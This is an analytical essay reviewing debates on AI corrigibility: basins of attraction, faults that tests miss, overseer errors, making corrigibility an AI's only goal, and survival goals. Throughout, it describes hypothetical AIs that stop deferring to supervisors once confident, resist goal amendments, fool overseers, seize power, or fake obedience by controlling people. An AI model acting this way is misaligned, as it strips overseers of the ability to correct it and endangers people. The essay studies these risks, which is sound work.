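Let $e_n$ be the error in the $n$-th generation of AI. If each redesign keeps a fraction $r$ of the old error and adds a new error $s$, then

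$$e_{n+1}=r\,e_n+s.$$

If each generation halves the error it inherits and adds 1 of its own ($r=\tfrac12$, $s=1$), an AI that starts with an error of 10 has successors with errors of 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the error approaches 2. If nothing gets corrected, $r=1$, and the error reaches 60 after 50 generations. A basin of attraction is the region in which $r$ stays below one. The starting goal can be quite far off, as long as the AI continues to accept correction.

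One commenter compared the basin to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe receives their signals and reprograms itself accordingly, they can fix almost anything about it. If they upload instructions that break the receiver, the probe can't receive any later signals.

An AI can go wrong in far more ways than a radio receiver. A sceptic about the basin argued that correction has to work in every direction in which an AI's mind might change. If there are a million such directions and each has a 99.9999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%. The usual reply is that the directions aren't independent, and that training moves an AI along relatively few of them. Christiano accepted that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. He also said that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training,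 and that an AI that has learned to be corrigible there might not be corrigible elsewhere.

Learning more about people can also make an AI less willing to defer to them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models a robot that learns its supervisor's preferences by observation. If the supervisor isn't perfectly rational, the robot loses its corrigibility as it becomes certain of those preferences.

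A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a plan is worth $+1$ if people want it and $-1$ if they don't, the supervisor judges plans correctly 90% of the time, and the robot thinks there is a probability $q$ that people want this one. If it lets the supervisor decide, it expects

$$0.9q-0.1(1-q)=q-0.1.$$

If the robot ignores the supervisor, its expected value is $2q-1$, which is higher than if it listens once $q$ exceeds 0.9. The robot therefore stops listening when it trusts its own judgement more than the supervisor's. If it is also wrong about what people want, it ignores the supervisor when people most need to correct it.

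Christiano's version of corrigibility doesn't depend on this kind of doubt. An AI that is corrigible in his sense would turn off because its overseer wants it to, even if it learns nothing new from her pressing the switch. But developers would have to train that disposition into the AI and know that they had succeeded.

### Faults that tests don't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this task to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can find and fix leaks and bad steering there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust, so they also need a theory of what storms and rust do to ships. Jeremy Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory of what happens to an AI that has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

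In one of Gillen's examples, based on human psychology, a mind seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. This works well while the imagined overseer is about as clever as the mind. If the mind becomes cleverer and the overseer doesn't, the overseer becomes easy to fool. An AI like this might avoid every action its imagined overseer would recognize as deadly and still poison the world's farmland through chemistry the overseer doesn't understand.

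Retraining may not help, because it can remove the bad behaviour developers noticed without removing its cause. The AI then passes the test, and developers have no remaining evidence of the fault. In the model behind the table, if tests can reveal only nine tenths of the error, the remaining tenth never shrinks, however slowly AI gains influence. Grace's slow case is reassuring only if the faults that could kill people show up in time.

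Gillen's critics asked why an AI couldn't notice and report a fault as it began to appear. He agreed that it could, but thought many such changes would be too quick for that, since someone who realizes that a habit is pointless may drop it at once. One critic replied that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages, after a long period of suspicion. Gillen thought this a decent analogy. Developers would be like a pastor trying to bring back a doubting believer, which sometimes works.

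He grants that every fault developers catch improves the odds a little, but considers this approach "near guaranteed to fail" by itself. He reached this estimate by imagining faults that could pass every available test, and he admits that searching creatively for them may exaggerate the risk. He would prefer to pause and develop AIs whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

### Mistakes in the overseer

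Even a perfectly corrigible AI can only be as good as the corrections it receives. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* starts from the fact that people can be wrong about their own values. If the overseer is wrong, the overseer and the AI together have distorted values, and the AI's willingness to be corrected doesn't fix them. Together they can reach good values only if human values themselves have a broad basin of attraction, meaning that people who start with mistaken values tend to move towards better ones.

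Dai worries most about mistakes that stop people from noticing other mistakes. People may refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or admire those who are certain more than those who have doubts. Many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them. People may also harm themselves through ignorance, for example by choosing to alter their own minds before anyone knows the effects.

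Dai adds that if human values do have a broad basin, there is less reason to prefer corrigibility to other approaches. An AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with a rough version and improve it. That approach might even be safer, since developers could examine what the AI had learned about how people change their minds and notice if it wasn't good enough.

Carlsmith notes that many starting points could lead to the same values after reflection, even if slightly different final values would produce very different futures. So a broad basin of starting points wouldn't refute the fragility argument.

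One commenter considered a system that tried to work out values roughly as people do, by looking for mistakes in its own reasoning. The commenter was fairly hopeful about it because people are less likely to be badly wrong about how to learn than about particular moral questions, and good habits of learning tend to expose bad ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, estimating that only about three people were working full-time on the relevant questions as they relate to AI.

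Dai's worry is less serious when the goal is human survival. Overseers from three hostile ideologies might never correct each other's values, but all three would stop an AI that was about to kill everyone. Human disagreement matters more when a plan kills only some people. A government at war might approve of such a plan, and a corrigible AI would have no objection of its own.

Another commenter asked whether people and an AI could take a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time and end up somewhere terrible, such as a world where everyone lies still with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The commenter suggested breaking ties between two possible futures by choosing the one in which humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This would count against the electrode world, because people living that way would die of thirst or be eaten if they had to survive as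 hunter-gatherers.

This survival target is demanding because it requires that people be able to stay alive without the machines. People sedated in hospital beds would not meet it. It might also penalize harmless changes that just adapted people to city life, and the commenter warned against using it as a goal to maximize.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to build an AI that accepts correction but also has a goal such as curing cancer or keeping humanity alive. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't cure anything afterwards. An AI doesn't have this conflict if all it wants is for a particular person or group, its "principal", to be able to guide and correct it.

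Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, add that such an AI might make itself more corrigible over time, because that would help it empower its principal. If told to maximize a company's profits, it would ask about time limits and acceptable methods, and make sure the principal could stop it at any point. They propose testing this in models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but report no results. According to Wilbin's summary of an October 2025 interview with Harms, there are essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the idea.

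The nearest experiment, in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), tests a different construction, which turns almost any goal into a version that accepts changes. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all changes to its goal without giving up any reward, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Because every prediction already assumes that the goal won't change, the AI gains nothing by actually preventing a change. This method made agents corrigible in small grid worlds, and it did the same for language models when Hudson applied it through their prompts. The results are encouraging for the basic idea, but prompting affects a model's behavior without changing what it learned in training, and grid worlds contain nothing like Gillen's storm.

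*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expresses the hope that training for corrigibility would carry over to new situations, because an AI that is corrigible may differ sharply from one that only pretends to be. But it notes that a corrigible AI may have to check in more often than users want. As AIs become more reliable, users may prefer ones that work without asking, so commercial pressure could weaken correction even if no AI resists it.

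In *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that an early attempt at Harms's proposal would make a superintelligence behave better. Harms has become more pessimistic, partly because of Gillen's arguments. He now thinks the picture of a basin hides the possibility that an AI may behave almost corrigibly even though making it fully corrigible would require building an almost entirely different mind.

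Harms also found a serious error in his own mathematics. He had tried to define a person's power as the difference between how well things go when their actions express one set of values and how well they go in a baseline case. An AI can increase that difference by making the baseline terrible. The baseline turned out to be the case in which people act on the values they really have, as they normally do, so an AI following the formula would have had a reason to ruin the world, and possibly to torture people. Harms has withdrawn the formula. None of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed that subtracting the baseline had turned an attempt at safety into a near miss.

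Harms's AI would also care about human survival only through its principal. In Potham and Harms's training examples, an AI that refuses to write Holocaust denial for its principal fails because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. By the same standard, an AI that refused to help its principal start a lethal epidemic would also fail. Harms calls his proposal extremely dangerous and would rather slow down AI development.

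Adding care for survival would bring back the conflict he wants to avoid. One commenter imagined an AI that resolves to always help one person unless that person tries to hurt someone else. Most people would approve of the exception, but the AI has decided for itself when to stop obeying. If it later mistakes an attempt to repair it for an attempt to hurt someone, it will resist the repair.

### Whether care for survival corrects itself

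A survival goal gives an AI no general reason to accept corrections to that goal. Suppose an AI wants to keep today's eight billion people alive, and those people ask its developers to include their future children. The amended AI would spend some of its effort on the children, which would slightly lower the original eight billion's odds of survival. The AI's present goal therefore gives it a reason to prevent the amendment. Similarly, an AI that counts cells in a dish as people has a reason to resist a correction that would exclude them.

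A goal of keeping humanity's chance of survival above a threshold is easier to amend than a goal of maximizing that chance. If an AI only has to keep the chance above 99%, and would still do so after the amendment, the survival part of its goal gives it no reason to object, though its other goals might.

In one online discussion, a participant predicted that kindness and a close imitation of it would diverge widely in an AI that kept improving itself, but that corrigibility and its imitation would not. An AI with imperfect kindness might decide that it could do more good with more power, and take it. An AI with imperfect corrigibility might think the same but would see that taking power without permission isn't corrigible, and stop. It would then never reach the extreme situations in which its small error becomes dangerous.

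Another participant thought the basin around corrigibility was probably small, because mathematical results suggest that corrigibility is hard to combine with consistent pursuit of a goal. They also said that people who can't understand an AI's proposals will just approve them. The first participant replied that GPT-5 was already useful without redesigning itself, and that humans would build its smarter successors. That reply is weaker if developers let AIs do most of the designing.

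By this comparison, care for survival resembles kindness. An AI that cares imperfectly about keeping people alive has a reason to gain power to protect them, and its goal gives it no reason to stop. Some writers expect more from imperfect goals. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* notes that value learning, in which an AI keeps improving its estimate of what people value, should converge on those values if it starts close enough. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* extends this to quite crude approximations, as long as they contain a bare minimum. It argues that people build AIs for a purpose, so a misaligned AI has a design flaw that its makers ought to correct. But an AI would act on that argument only if it already cared about its makers' purpose, and a goal of counting living people and keeping the number up doesn't include caring about that purpose.

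Developers could tell the AI to do what they mean by keeping people alive, which would spare them from listing every human value. But in a footnote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it more important that the AI let people modify it when they find a mistake, even if that would drastically change what it does. They think this requires damaging the AI's ability to steer towards its goal, and that the damage would be hard to maintain as the AI became more capable. In another note, they say they mostly wouldn't expect a preference of this general kind to survive once a young AI began reflecting on and modifying itself.

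They give no detailed argument for that expectation there, and it isn't obviously right. An AI that really wants to do what people mean has the same reason to keep that goal as a paperclip maximizer has to keep wanting paperclips. The danger is greater if the AI has only a loose collection of habits that resemble this desire, because it could drop some of them on reflection.

Another suggestion is to give AIs respect for other agents' autonomy. A commenter on Carlsmith's work on fragility imagined many agents that each shape their own part of the future and want the others to keep control of theirs. Such an agent could pursue its own values as hard as it liked within its part, and a mistake in those values would affect only that part. The commenter thought values that included this respect wouldn't be fragile, but wasn't sure the respect itself would survive reflection.

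If an AI leaves the Earth to its inhabitants, they can go on correcting their own laws and beliefs, which could be considerably better for them than bare survival. They still can't correct what the AI does with the rest of the galaxy. The AI also has to draw the right boundary between what belongs to humans and what it may use. If it decides that sunlight belongs to whoever collects it first, it could take the sunlight people need to survive while still respecting their autonomy on the ground.

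### What people would need besides time

A survival target seems to have another advantage, since people who stay alive can fix things later. If people under a flawed AI had a 1% chance each year of correcting it, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries, which would make staying alive extremely valuable.

But suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the AI makes its control permanent. The chance that the correction comes first is then about

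$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.10}\approx 9\%,$$

and it remains 9% even if people live for a million years. If the AI already has permanent control, the chance is zero. Extra time helps only while people have some way to use it.

An AI could even keep people alive so that it can pretend to be corrected by them. A commenter on Dai's post imagined one that keeps the last few humans as a small breeding population and installs control systems in them so that they always ask for more paperclips, which lets it go on "obeying". The commenter noted that this is probably far outside Christiano's basin, since almost anyone asked beforehand would have objected. But a goal of keeping humanity alive doesn't rule it out. In a gentler version from the book's supplement, an AI lets humanity grow and change but keeps nudging it towards the AI's own strange preferences. People might then spend centuries debating how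 to improve the AI and always reach the conclusions it steered them towards.

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because users noticed the problem, the company ran the servers, and it still had the previous version. People who survived under a powerful AI would need something similar to change its goals. They would have to be able to find out what the AI was doing from sources it didn't control, and judge it with minds it hadn't altered. They would need a better goal to give it, and either the AI would have to accept their decision or they would have to control something it couldn't do without. They would also have to act before the AI had used up whatever they wanted to save.

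A survival goal does not by itself protect people's freedom, their access to accurate information, or their ability to correct the AI. An AI that maximized survival would confine or mislead people if that made their survival slightly more certain. Developers would have to add the ability to correct the AI as a separate requirement. This would partly conflict with the survival goal, because a principal who can change the AI's goal can also delete the part that protects everyone else. Making the goal unchangeable would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from repairing the goal.

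The same difficulty arises for an AI that enforces a treaty between two rivals, because neither side could trust it if the other could reprogram it. Christiano has imagined such an AI answering to a kind of court, which could be slow and expensive because it would rarely have to act. He acknowledged that how to construct the court remains a problem. For a survival goal, the court would also have to outlast any government that wanted the protection removed, and the AI must not be able to persuade its judges.
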